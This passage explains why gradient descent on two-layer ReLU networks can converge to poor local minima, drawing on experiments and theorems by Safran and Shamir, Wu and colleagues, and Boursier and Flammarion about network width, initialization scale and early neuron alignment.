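| 20 | 94.0% | not tested |

With no extra neurons, gradient descent goes from very rarely ending at a poor minimum to almost always doing so as the network grows. One extra neuron nearly eliminates poor minima for small $k$, but they become common in the same way at larger $k$. With two or more extra neurons, Safran and Shamir found none at any size they tried. Finding none in 1,000 runs means that the true share of runs ending at a poor minimum is probably below 0.3%, but that share could still rise for larger networks, as it did with one extra neuron.

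These minima are poor only because a perfect solution exists. At $n=k=20$ their average loss is 0.033, compared with about 3.4 for the best constant output, so the network has learned almost all of the target function.

Extra neurons help because they add directions in which the loss can decrease. As we saw earlier, with a continuous range of inputs, splitting one neuron into two usually turns a poor minimum into a saddle. With a finite training set, this doesn't always happen. The fifty-neuron run had ten times as many neurons as training examples and still ended at a poor minimum because its starting weights were tiny.

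### Why tiny starting weights can cause failure

The fifty-neuron network fitted all five examples when Wu and colleagues made its starting weights 175 times larger, raising their standard deviation from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $8.75\times10^{-4}$.

The difference comes from timing. On the first plateau, the main group grows at a rate of about 0.38 per unit of training time, so starting 175 times larger shortens the plateau by $\ln175/0.38\approx14$ units, or about 14,000 steps.

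With the larger initial weights, the first neurons become large while others are still turning. Their growth changes the errors, which changes the directions the remaining neurons turn towards. Four groups form, one for each of the function's four corners. With the tiny initial weights, two of these groups merge into the other two before any neuron grows, leaving the network with too few corners.

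Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved that this kind of failure can happen at any width. Their theorem covers a range of data sets with three examples, including inputs $-0.9$, $0$ and $0.9$ with targets $1$, $0.1$ and $1$, where each neuron also has a bias. Two neurons fit these targets exactly:

$$\max(0,\,0.1-x)+\max(0,\,x/0.9).$$

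Gradient flow from small initial weights instead converges to the least-squares line, which here is the constant $0.7$. The initial scale must be below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the number of neurons.

The inputs, each multiplied by its target, sum to $(0,\,2.1)$. While the weights are tiny, every neuron with a positive output weight either turns towards this direction, where it is active on all three examples, or dies. Neurons with a negative output weight shrink. The surviving neurons with positive output weights then grow together and act as a single neuron, which can produce only a straight line over these examples.

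For the straight-line fit, the errors are $-0.3$, $0.6$ and $-0.3$. The loss would fall if a neuron with a positive output weight were active on only the first or only the last example, but no such neuron remains. A new neuron with a negative output weight cannot help, because every ReLU bends upwards and subtracting one would make the fit worse or leave it unchanged.

This also explains why the result is compatible with proofs by Chizat and Bach and by Wojtowytsch that infinitely wide networks reach a global minimum. Those proofs require neurons pointing in every direction throughout training. Training preserves this property if the activation is smooth, or if it is a ReLU and the data set is infinite. With ReLU neurons and finitely many examples, the early turning can leave some directions without neurons.

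Whether gradient descent ends at a local minimum or a saddle depends on the starting weights. The theorem assumes that each neuron starts with an output weight at least as large in magnitude as the norm of its input weight vector. If it is strictly larger, the difference between their squares, which training conserves, keeps every output weight away from zero, and the final point is a local minimum. If the two are equal, neurons that shrink during training can approach zero weights, and the final point can be a saddle. Such starts have zero volume in weight space, so this is consistent with the rule that gradient descent avoids saddles from *almost* every start.

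Ordinary random weights do not meet the theorem's assumption, so some output weights are small enough to change sign during training. These sign changes supply positive neurons in the missing directions, and with enough neurons, the network fits the three examples perfectly. But when Boursier and Flammarion trained a network from such weights on a larger data set, it ended up equivalent to a network of five neurons, although an exact fit needed eight.

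More training data do not necessarily prevent gradient descent from ending at a poor local minimum. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), a follow-up paper, studies data from a linear model with $d$ inputs. With on the order of $d^3\log d$ examples, starting weights on the order of $1/d$ are small enough for the neurons to gather along two opposite directions. The resulting function may still predict new data well, since a simple function that does not fit every training example can be closer to the true function than one that does.

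If a network is wide enough and its starting weights are very large, gradient descent provably reaches zero training loss, but the weights hardly move and the network may predict badly on new inputs. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate scale for the starting weights may be the best compromise. For the five-point problem, the smallest scale that leads to zero loss is between $5\times10^{-6}$ and $8.75\times10^{-4}$. Wu and colleagues leave open how to find this scale in general.
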